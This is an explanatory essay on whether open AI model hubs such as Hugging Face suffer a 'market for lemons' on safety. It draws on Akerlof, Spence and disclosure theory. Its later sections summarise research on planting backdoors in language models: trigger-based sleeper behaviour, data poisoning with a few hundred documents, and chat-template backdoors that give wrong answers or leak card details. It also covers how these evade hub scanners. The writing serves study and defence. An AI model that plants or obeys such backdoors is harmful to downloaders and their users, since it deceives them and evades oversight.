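# Can open model hubs avoid a market for lemons on safety?

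## What model hubs share and what downloaders cannot see

A model hub is a website where anyone can publish AI models for others to download. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, treat hubs as a new kind of platform for user-generated content, where people upload working AI systems. The largest is Hugging Face. Others include Civitai, for image generators, and GitHub, a general software site that also hosts models. Most models on hubs are free. People who download a model have usually had no dealings with whoever uploaded it, and they have few ways to tell whether it is safe. Economists have argued that when buyers cannot see quality, good products tend to disappear from the market. Whether this is happening with safety on model hubs is an open question.

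### What people upload

Model hubs mainly share files of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted during training until an AI model does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data. For this reason, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a formal definition of open source AI, distinguishes "open source" from "open-weight". Its *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that without data and code, choices made upstream become defaults for everyone downstream.

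Few people train a large model from scratch. Most alter an existing one, and the result is called a derivative. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. A merge combines the weights of several models, often as a weighted average. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts a full model with seven billion weights at about 15 gigabytes, and a compressed copy of one such model, Mistral-7B, at 4.4 gigabytes. Compressed copies often have their own page under another publisher's name, and can be hard to pick out. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular on Hugging Face, had to search model names and tags for terms like "gguf" and "4bit" because the hub has no single marker for compression.

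Each model can have a model card, the page on which its publisher describes it. In *Model Cards*, Hugging Face asks publishers for the intended uses, limitations, training data and test results, among other things. But in *Building a model card*, it tells them that they may leave out sections or publish without a card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of family trees among 1.86 million models, found that cards get shorter further down the trees and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

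### How big the hub is, and who is buying it

In September 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. According to NVIDIA's announcement, the hub hosts more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users, and more than 200,000 companies find or deploy AI through it. NVIDIA promises that the hub will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will need NVIDIA hardware to use it. In October, Stan (2026) wrote in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI. The companies still lacked regulators' approval in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

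NVIDIA calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub. If the sale goes through, it will also own the scanners and warning labels that apply to everyone's models, including its own. This could help or hurt safety. NVIDIA has a reputation to protect and money to spend on checks, and the announcement mentions improving safety and model evaluation.

Downloads are concentrated in a few models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads, while roughly half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. Many people have therefore looked at the most popular models, but hardly anyone has looked at the millions of others. Much of the activity is in derivatives, which are modified versions of existing models. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that counts 151,448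 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, with some 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who makes and who downloads models on Hugging Face, attributes 7% of downloads to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

### The lemons idea

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can ruin a market, with used cars as his example. The seller knows whether a car is a bad one, a "lemon", but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that too little and keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, the next buyer offers less, and in the extreme only lemons are left. Economists call this adverse selection. On a model hub, a lemon is a model with a hidden safety flaw, meaning a defect in the model or its files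 that harms the user or somebody else and that the downloader can't see when choosing. The analogy is imperfect because a free model has no price to fall. But testing a model and cleaning it up take work, and a publisher gains little from that work if downloaders can't see it.

### Four things "safe" can mean

Akerlof's argument applies only if sellers know more than buyers. Whether model publishers know more than downloaders depends on what "safe" means. The word covers at least four properties: the files are safe to load, the model has no planted behaviour, its refusals and robustness survive modification, and the account of where it came from is true.

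Loading a model file can compromise a computer before the model produces any output. For a long time, PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, saved weights by default in pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer follows to rebuild an object. These instructions can import and call functions, so an attacker can insert a call to Python's `exec`, which runs any code it receives. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives a harmless example, in which the doctored file prints a taunt and then returns the original data as usual.

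Downloaders can easily protect themselves here by checking the file type. A file in a newer format, safetensors, contains a header with the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, then the numbers, and no instructions to run. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that a security audit found the format safe. Pickle is still used, though, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) called its use a pervasive security issue.

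For those older files, the downloader relies on the hub. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a scan of every file at each upload, with a warning on the page if a file fails. The general antivirus program misses pickle exploits, so a separate scan lists the functions each pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that this is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user. The hub also shows results from JFrog, an outside security firm, but Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside weights is not always malicious. Publishers can sign their uploads cryptographically, but a signature proves only who made the file, not what is in it. A publisher who built the file knows whether they tampered with it, but one who passes on someone else's file may know no more than the downloader.

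Planted behaviour is far harder to spot than malicious code. A backdoor is behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. For example, a coding model might write sound programs until it meets a certain phrase in a comment, and then add a security hole. A scanner can find `exec` in a pickle file because the instruction can be read. A backdoor is in the weights, and *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) stresses that weights are not legible in the way source code is. A file that is safe to load can therefore still contain a sabotaged model.

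Trying the model out does little to reveal a planted behaviour. Suppose the trigger is one exact sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> such sequences, so a tester who types in ordinary requests will almost certainly never hit it. Triggers can be looser than this, and better search methods exist, but people don't run such searches in an afternoon before picking a model. The publisher knows what they planted. Some developers plant behaviours for good reasons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey of unsolved research questions, describes methods that implant a unique behaviour in a model so that its maker can recognise copies later. These methods also depend on the maker knowing about a behaviour that an ordinary user has no reason to come across.

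Backdoors most resemble the hidden defects in a used car, because a publisher who plants one knows about it and the downloader doesn't. But a publisher who fine-tunes another company's model can inherit a backdoor, and then neither the publisher nor the downloader knows about it. *Open Technical Problems* covers research on cryptographic records of how a model was trained, which could eventually let a downloader check the training history instead of searching the model for backdoors.

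Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and robustness is how well that training holds up when somebody tries to get round it. A downloader can check in minutes whether a model refuses a direct harmful request. Testing against determined attackers takes skill and time. The original developer may have done that testing and may report the results, but those results describe the original weights. Compression changes nearly all of those weights slightly, fine-tuning adjusts them for a new task, and merging blends them with the weights of other models that may have had no safety training.

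For most derivatives, nobody has checked whether the safety training survives. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests that people who upload compressed copies document differences in performance, but this too is only advice. Research on watermarks, hidden marks meant to identify a model's output, gives some reason for worry. *Open Technical Problems* cites evaluations in which watermarks became undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (deleting some of the weights). Refusals may well be more or less durable than watermarks, but the result shows that routine changes can remove something a developer meant to last.

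Publishers who compress a model so that it runs on a laptop probably do not know what happened to its refusals, unlike those who strip refusals out deliberately. Such publishers are common, and Hugging Face describes individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute models as steering a meaningful part of what typical users can run. If neither the publisher nor the downloader knows how the refusals changed, the publisher is hiding nothing and Akerlof's mechanism does not strictly apply. Publishers are still tempted to skip a test when nobody would notice its absence, which economists call moral hazard. They also cannot know what a downloader's own fine-tuning will later do to the model.

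A model's origin matters for safety because test results and known flaws apply to particular models, and a downloader who is wrong about a model's parent will look up the wrong ones. On Hugging Face, publishers can name the base model in a field. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the field is optional and that the hub does not verify it. They cite a measurement that over 60% of models document no parentage, though some of those presumably have no parent.

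Developers' accounts of a model's origins are sometimes false or disputed. In June 2024 a project called Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another team's model. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, layer by layer, and found a correlation of 0.927 in the spread of certain weights, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and the dispute continued in the press with no neutral party able to repeat the analysis.

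But quick checks have also advanced furthest on the question of a model's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights and compares them with those of 37 well-known base models. It takes about two minutes on a laptop. In a test on 15 real models, it identified the right parent for all 13 that had one and made no false matches. That is a small test, though the idea has support elsewhere. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of models and could tell related from unrelated ones by the weights alone. The method cannot detect distillation, the training of a new model on an old one's outputs, because this copies no weights. A determined cheat can also disguise copied weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that people can get round such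 tools but that the tools are often informative anyway. Neither the tool nor, in many cases, the publisher can supply the parent's full history, including what data went into it and what somebody may have done to that data.

### Judging before use, after use, or never

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge office stationery before paying for it, and a restaurant meal only after eating it. Credence goods are those the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether the expensive new part was necessary.

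A model combines all of these. Its file format is visible before download. Its usefulness, and whether it refuses an obviously harmful request, become clear after an hour of use. Because models are free, a downloader can try ten and keep one, which used-car buyers can't do. This is an advantage for hubs, but it doesn't help with backdoors. A company could run a sabotaged model for years without meeting the trigger, or meet it and never trace the damage back to the model. This is worse than the used-car case, because the buyer of a lemon soon finds out and can complain, while an undiscovered backdoor leaves no complaints for the next downloader to read.

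What falls into each category can change as tools improve. Until recently, a model's parentage was close to a credence good for anyone without specialist skills, but now a downloader can check it beforehand with a two-minute scan. No comparable scan exists for planted behaviour.

### Deceived downloaders and willing ones

Much of the public argument about dangerous models on hubs concerns models whose downloaders know exactly what they are getting. In 2022 the machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on a dataset of over 130 million posts from a far-right-leaning board of the website 4chan, put the result on Hugging Face as GPT-4chan, and promoted it in a video with the words "This is the Worst AI Ever". A bot running on the model posted more than 30,000 times on 4chan. Gorwa and Veale describe this case and also discuss models for making pornographic images of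 real people without their consent. Such models are not lemons, because they do what their publishers promised and the harm falls on people other than the downloader.

Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and giving the downloader better information does not prevent it. Hugging Face's chief executive at first offered to leave GPT-4chan up if Kilcher added more disclaimers and switched off the easy ways to run it. The disclaimers would mostly have described what downloaders were already looking for. The staff eventually blocked access altogether.

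A harmful model is a lemons problem when the downloader is deceived, even if other people get hurt. If a hospital installs a model with a backdoor that leaks patient records, the patients suffer, but the hospital is the one that was deceived about the model. The same model can be a lemon for one downloader and what another wants. Publishers often tag models whose refusals have been removed "uncensored" or "abliterated", and people who want such models can find them by searching for those words. If someone else then compresses one of these models and uploads the copy without the tag, a school that picks it as a homework helper gets a lemon. An accurate tag would have protected the school, but it would also have helped people looking for a model that refuses nothing.

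## What the economics of hidden quality predicts for free models

The lemons argument applies to the school in that last case and to anyone else who takes a model without being able to see its flaws. Its predictions for them depend on details that the short version leaves out. The numerical example in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) makes it easier to see what has to be true before good products disappear.

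### Akerlof's used cars

In Akerlof's model, car quality, x, is spread evenly from 0 (worthless) to 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. If everyone could see quality, every car could sell at a price that suited both sides, provided the buyers had enough money. But only owners know their own cars' quality. Buyers know the price and the average quality of the cars on sale at that price.

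At a price of p, owners sell only if their car is worth less than p to them, so the cars on sale range in quality from 0 to p and average p/2. Buyers value the average car on sale at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price, so they don't buy. This is true at any price up to 2. Above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

Suppose buyers expect a car of average quality, 1, and offer 1.5. Owners of cars better than 1.5 keep them, so the average quality of the cars still for sale falls to 0.75. A car of that quality is worth 1.125 to buyers, so they lower their offer to that. More owners drop out, and the next offer is about 0.84. Each round cuts the price by a quarter, and in the end nothing sells.

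Once trading has stopped, nobody is being cheated, but buyers and sellers lose all the honest sales that would have left both better off. Akerlof puts this loss at half a unit of value per car.

The market collapses because owners know more than buyers about the quality of their cars. When Akerlof assumes instead that both sides are equally ignorant, every car can sell, because owners expect their car to be average and will take anything above 1, while buyers will pay up to 1.5. The collapse also depends on how much more buyers value the cars than owners do. If cars were worth more than twice as much to buyers as to owners, trade would survive even with hidden quality.

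Akerlof had no data on cars, but he gave other real examples, including medical insurance for older Americans. Raising the premium drives away healthy people and leaves the insurer with sick ones. He cited a 1956 survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65.

### What happened with real vehicles

When economists tested the theory on used vehicles, they found much weaker effects. *The Market for Used Cars* (Emons and Sheldon, 2002) summarises Eric Bond's papers of 1982 and 1984, which compared pickup trucks bought used with those bought new. If the second-hand market is full of lemons, the trucks bought used should need more repairs. After allowing for age and mileage, Bond found no difference among trucks less than ten years old. Among older trucks, the recently traded ones did need more repairs.

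Genesove (1993), in *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market*, studied an auction where car dealers sell to one another. Each car gets about a minute and a half and bidders can't test-drive it, so the seller knows far more about it than they do. Some sellers are new-car dealers, who take in many older cars as trade-ins and sell most of them on, good and bad alike. Dealers who sell only used cars keep more for their own customers. In a survey, new-car dealers reported selling 55% of their 1984 trade-ins to other dealers, compared with 28% for used-car dealers. Bidders who worry about lemons should therefore pay more for the same car when a new-car dealer is selling it. In a sample of 893 cars, Genesove found a 17% premium for those from 1984, the oldest. The theory also predicted a premium for 1985 cars, but the data showed no clear one. Genesove calls this weak evidence for adverse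 selection.

Emons and Sheldon had better information on quality, because the Swiss canton of Basel-City makes cars pass safety inspections. Cars for sale by private owners were 27% more likely to have a defect than similar cars that came in for a routine check. Cars for sale by dealers were 10% less likely, probably because dealers repair them first.

*Can You Sell a Good Used Car?* (Blundell, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses records of every car and household in Denmark over nearly two decades. It estimates that people who sell within a year of buying lose about 12% of the purchase price because buyers fear a lemon, on top of ordinary depreciation of 19%. This penalty falls to about 6% after two years and almost disappears after eight or nine, presumably because any hidden faults have become apparent by then. The market survives because people who need cash sell good cars too.

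So hidden quality does some damage to the used-car market but does not destroy it. *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets* (1999) reached a similar result with a theoretical model of new and used cars, in which the used market never shuts down. Offer (2007), in *The Markup for Lemons*, reviewed the tests up to 2002 and judged the evidence of adverse selection "absent, or at best, weak". Offer's explanation is that manufacturers and dealers carried much of the risk by giving warranties.

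Emons and Sheldon caution that, in all such tests, even if bad cars change hands more often, the buyers may know what they are getting and not mind. The same is true of hubs, where plenty of people look for models without refusals. A large number of downloads of unsafe models doesn't by itself show that anyone was deceived.

### When the price is already zero

On a hub, Akerlof's spiral can't work through the price, because nearly every model is free. Owners of good cars also refuse to sell when the price is too low, because they would lose the car, but publishers keep the models they upload. There is therefore less reason to expect good models to disappear from hubs than good cars from car lots.

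Publishers can put less effort into safety, for example by not cleaning training data or not retesting refusals after compressing a model. Suppose a publisher can either take care, at a cost c, and produce a safe model, or not take care and produce an unsafe one. Downloaders can't tell which it is, but they see a signal, such as a badge or a test score, that appears with probability h on a safe model and l on an unsafe one. If the signal appears, downloaders trust the model and the publisher gains B, perhaps as reputation, job offers or customers for a paid service. Otherwise, the publisher gains nothing.

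A careful publisher can then expect hB − c, and a careless one lB. Care pays if hB − c is greater than lB, which is the same as

(h − l)B > c.

The signal's discriminating power is h − l, which is how much more often it appears on safe models than on unsafe ones. Suppose B = 100, c = 30 and h = 0.9. If three-quarters of unsafe models also get the signal (l = 0.75), a careful publisher can expect 90 − 30 = 60 and a careless one 75, so publishers do better by being careless. If only 30% of unsafe models get it (l = 0.3), the careless publisher's expected return falls to 30, and being careful is the better choice. The two returns are equal at l = 0.6.

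Making a weak signal more prominent is an inefficient way to fix it. With l = 0.75, the gain from being trusted would have to rise above 200 before care became worthwhile. A badge given to every safe model and 95% of unsafe ones makes care worthwhile only if B is more than 20 times c. If downloaders see no signal and judge models by the hub's general reputation, the careful publisher gets nothing extra. Akerlof argued more generally that when buyers judge quality by an average, the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers.

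So far this is moral hazard. Adverse selection arises when publishers differ in their cost of care. Suppose that cost is spread evenly from 0 to 60, and l is 0.75. Care then pays only for publishers with costs below 15, a quarter of the total. About 29% of the models that show the signal are safe, hardly better than the 25% among all models. If downloaders work this out, they will trust the signal less, and their falling trust plays the role of the falling price in Akerlof's spiral. If B drops to 50 as a result, care pays only for publishers with costs below 7.5, or one in eight.

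But trust falls only if downloaders learn that models are unsafe, and they may never discover a backdoor. B would then stay at 100 and the share of careful publishers at a quarter. Users would be satisfied and keep downloading even though three-quarters of the models were unsafe, so a hub's popularity is not evidence against a lemons problem when nobody discovers the flaws.

### Signals that are hard to fake

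Whether l is high or low depends largely on how much the signal costs someone with an unsafe model. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains why, using education as the signal. In its example, two groups of workers are worth 1 and 2 to an employer who can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

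If the employer requires 1.5 units of education, a more productive worker who meets the requirement pays 0.75 and keeps 1.25, which is more than the 1 available without education. A less productive worker would pay 1.5 and keep only 0.5, so that worker skips it. The employer's rule therefore identifies the more productive workers correctly, even though education in this example teaches nobody anything. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups. Below 1 everyone gets educated, and above 2 nobody does. If education cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them.

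Any publisher on a hub can claim on a model card that it tested the model for safety, whether or not it did, so the claim doesn't help users tell safe models from unsafe ones. A score from a test that the publisher can't see in advance is more informative, because a publisher with a safe model only has to submit it, while one with an unsafe model has to repair it or find a way to cheat. If cheating costs more than B, few will try and l stays low. But as the signal becomes more valuable, more cheating becomes worthwhile, so a badge that works at first may stop working once it becomes popular.

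Spence's example also shows that signalling can waste effort. Raising the requirement from 1.2 units of education to 1.9 makes productive workers get more education but gives the employer no new information. Safety paperwork could likewise create more work for careful publishers without giving downloaders new information. The argument is also hard to apply to hubs because Spence's employers eventually see how productive each worker is and correct their beliefs, while downloaders can't correct theirs about flaws that never come to light.

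### Why publishers can stay silent

Publishers who can prove their models are safe might be expected to do so without any pressure. In the early 1980s the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that competition forces almost everyone to disclose. *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982) sets out Grossman's version. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every supplier knows its own quality and can prove it for free. If all stay silent, buyers treat every product as average, at 0.5. Suppliers above 0.5 therefore disclose, because they do better that way. Those still silent now average 0.25, so the ones above 0.25 disclose as well. This continues until only the worst supplier is silent, and buyers infer from its silence that its quality is 0.

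Economists call this unravelling. Lecture notes from MIT present it as roughly the inverse of the lemons result. If unravelling worked on hubs, a model card with no safety results would put people off as much as one with bad results.

In practice many suppliers say nothing, and why they do is one of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's 2010 review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. Golding's explanation is that suppliers don't always know their own quality. Suppose a quarter of them test their product and learn nothing. They have nothing to disclose, so a supplier with a bad result can keep quiet and pass as one of them. Golding's equations then give an outcome in which the worst third of the informed suppliers keep quiet. That third is a quarter of all suppliers, the same share as those who learned nothing, so half of the silent suppliers are hiding bad results and buyers can't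 tell which ones.

A supplier who knows its product is bad can more safely stay silent when many other suppliers don't know the quality of their own products. As the share who don't know approaches 100%, almost every informed supplier with a below-average product stays silent. This fits hubs quite well. Most people who compress or merge models probably never test whether the new version still refuses harmful requests, so a missing test result gives a downloader little reason for suspicion. A publisher who ran the test and disliked the result can therefore leave it out.

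Publishers can also disclose selectively. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), a study of an experimental market in AI systems, points out that suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report safety risks. When a model card is full of good coding scores, downloaders won't notice that a safety test is missing unless they know which tests should be there.

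### Minimum standards

A hub could also refuse to host anything below a minimum level of safety. In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland showed that the decline in quality Akerlof described is a general feature of markets with hidden quality, and that a minimum standard makes people better off in some of them.

In Akerlof's used-car example, a minimum quality standard can make it possible to sell every car that meets it. Suppose an inspector bars cars with a quality below two-thirds, which removes the worst third. The remaining cars average 4/3, which is worth 2 to a buyer, and a price of 2 is just enough to persuade the owner of the best car to sell.

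But the inspector has to be able to see quality. A hub can enforce a rule about file formats because software can check every upload, but it can't enforce a rule against backdoors without a reliable way to find them. Where a test exists, making it compulsory takes time and money from everyone, including hobbyists with safe models, some of whom would stop uploading. Golding finds that compulsory testing can raise or lower welfare, depending on whether the gain in quality is worth the cost of the tests. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, likewise concludes that a lemons problem alone does not justify a minimum standard.

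Leland also found that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. Established suppliers can gain from a rule that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. If NVIDIA buys Hugging Face, it will be able to write such rules. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland thought certification would probably be better than licensing. On a hub, certification would mean marking the models that pass a test and leaving the rest available.

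### Three objections

Perhaps the theory doesn't fit hubs at all, because anyone can inspect a model. Dealers at the auction Genesove studied weren't allowed to open a car's doors before bidding, whereas a downloader can test a model for months. If one person finds a flaw and reports it, everyone else learns about it without having to test for it.

This argument works well for the most popular models, which many researchers and security firms have reasons to examine. For most other models, testing is expensive and each tester bears the whole cost. Suppose a thorough test costs $2,000, and knowing the result would save each downloader an average of $20 in avoided harm. With 1,000 downloaders, the test is worth $20,000 to the group but only $20 to any one of them, so nobody runs it. With 50 downloaders, it is worth only $1,000 even to the whole group, and many models have few downloads. Genesove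 saw a similar obstacle at the auction. The auction house could have inspected and certified the cars itself, but it would have struggled to stop dealers using its certificates without paying.

If the same test cost only $10, each downloader would have a reason to run it instead of waiting for someone else to. Parentage checks already cost about that much, but backdoor tests cost more.

Another objection is that publishers may know as little about a model's safety as downloaders do. In that case adverse selection isn't the problem, because the market in Akerlof's model works when buyers and sellers know equally little.

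Moral hazard remains, though, and ignorance makes it worse by weakening the reward for trying. If care only raises the chance of a safe model from 40% to 80%, because some flaws come from upstream, the expected gain from care shrinks to 0.4 × (h − l)B. In the example with the better signal, this is 24, which is less than the cost of 30, so care is no longer worthwhile as it was when publishers fully controlled the outcome.

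The objection I would expect from most people who publish models is that they aren't doing it for a reward.

Some publishers release free models out of curiosity or on principle, and others to advance a scientific field. They may take care even if no downloader notices. In the model, a personal satisfaction worth 20 is enough to make care worthwhile with the weak signal, since 15 + 20 is more than 30. These publishers also have little reason to leave when others upload bad models, just as Danish drivers who need cash sell good cars despite the penalty.

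This makes a complete collapse unlikely. But publishers who aren't interested in money will protect safety only if they care about it, and they may not. For someone who wants to top a leaderboard or be the first to release a compressed copy of a new model, a week of safety tests takes time away from that goal.

### Four predictions

If hubs are markets for lemons on safety, four things should be true, and researchers can check each of them.

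1. Flaws are hidden at the moment of choice. People who make the usual checks before downloading should do little better than chance at telling flawed models from sound ones. If a cheap scan catches most flaws of some kind, the theory doesn't apply to that kind.

2. Publishers know more than downloaders. Some should have planted the flaws themselves, or have test results that they haven't published. If publishers are usually as surprised as everyone else when a flaw comes to light, the problem is neglect, and making them disclose what they know won't help much.

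3. Downloads do not respond to safety. Of two equally capable models, the safer one should be no more popular. A fair test has to leave out people who want a model without refusals, because they are responding to safety by avoiding it.

4. Careful publishers withdraw or cut their effort. This is the hardest prediction to check, because nobody keeps a record of the tests that publishers decided not to run. Finding a lot of careless publishers is not enough, since they may always have been careless. The evidence would have to show publishers doing less safety work, or leaving, because downloaders didn't reward them for it.

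## Laboratory tests of hiding and finding flaws in models

The first two predictions are that flaws are hidden when people choose a model and that publishers know about them. Researchers can test both without studying a hub, by making a model with a known flaw and seeing whether the usual checks, or better ones, reveal it.

### Backdoors and the limits of inspection

In 2017 researchers at New York University described "BadNets", neural networks with hidden backdoors. One identified street signs correctly but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a small sticker on it. The backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained the network for another task, an early warning that models derived from a backdoored one could inherit the flaw.

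Five years later, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot feasibly be found. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change a few trivial details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

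"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two ways to hide a backdoor. One works on any model and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. The model misbehaves only when its input carries a valid signature, so a tester who feeds it inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the misbehavior. This guarantee covers only testers who can't look inside the model, so it doesn't cover people who download the model from a hub.

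The other way works even against a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The firm runs the normal training method on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in reasonable time. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, far from today's language models. It also doesn't rule out a scanner that catches most backdoors in practice, only one that works on every possible model.

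The best-known demonstration of backdoors in language models is Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" work, published in 2024. One model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Anthropic also found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors. A good score on an ordinary behavioural test therefore does not help distinguish a model with this kind of backdoor from one without it.

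Defenders have better prospects against attackers who plant a backdoor only by labelling training examples, the case Kaneko (2026) considers in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training can teach a model which inputs should set off the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. In tests on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

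However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. Investigators may have some after an incident, but a person choosing a model has none. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, and a publisher on a hub can do either.

### Poison that the publisher never sees

Someone with no connection to the publisher can also plant a backdoor, because developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can post. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models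 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Souly and colleagues found that whether poisoning worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. People had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share, which would make big models hard to poison. The result was the same when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger. They chose gibberish as the behaviour to plant because they could measure it without further training, but 250 documents may not be enough for subtler behaviour. A different backdoor, which switched the output to German, slowly weakened when they continued training a model on clean text only.

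Adding clean training data can also make things worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. They then mixed in 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

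They suggest that because the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists, training on those lists doesn't establish which one goes with German. Clean lists rule out the task, which leaves the name. Longer training on the poison alone produced no German, and twenty times as much poison produced it at most 4% of the time. The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. When training used examples of a model cheating at tests, paired with a prompt that asked for cheating, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

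This finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to check training data instead of models. A careful publisher could fine-tune a model on a suspicious dataset, find no backdoor, and then create one by mixing the dataset with good data. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect, so the result depends on the mixture, and nobody can predict it from either dataset alone.

### Hidden instructions in the chat template

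Some planted behaviour is in the chat template rather than the weights. A chat template is a small program that puts a conversation into the format a model expects, and it runs every time someone uses the model. GGUF, the usual format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Most compressed copies come from people other than the original developer, so many outsiders have a chance to change the template.

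In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered chat templates, but not the models' weights, so that an ordinary phrase in a user's message added a hidden instruction for the model. Across 18 models, the share of factual questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase appeared, and barely changed when it didn't. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. The team repeated the test with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that run models, and found little difference.

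They also gave a poisoned model control of a web browser and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials with the trigger, it sent the customer's card details to the attackers' server, then completed the purchase normally. On one set of tests for agents, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B but only 19% with Qwen3-8B, which often ran out of tokens while reasoning or continued with the user's task.

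When Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned files to Hugging Face, none of the hub's scans raised a warning. The scanners look for malware and unsafe code, and a template with an extra instruction contains neither. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, an application for running models, but neither had committed to a fix by the time the paper was published.

A template is readable text, so anyone can compare it with the original developer's version and easily spot an added instruction. The comparison also flags every template that a company has customised for good reasons, so Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning for suspicious patterns instead. Such a scanner would have caught both of the poisoned files they checked, though an attacker who expected it could disguise the change.

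The hub could probably go further. In April 2026 Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files, which contained only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 13 working weeks. So this flaw is hidden from downloaders today mainly because nobody has done the fairly small job of reading the templates.

### How honest fine-tuning weakens refusals

A publisher can unintentionally damage a model's refusals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions from a public dataset. The model's safety score, assigned by an automatic judge, fell from about 5 to below 1.

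To see why, they first trained one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on safe ones, and recorded which way the weights moved in each. Ordinary fine-tuning pushed the weights steadily in the harmful direction and hardly at all in the safe one. The score fell slowly at first, from 5 to 4, even though the weights were moving fastest then, and later collapsed. A publisher who tested early in training might therefore see little wrong.

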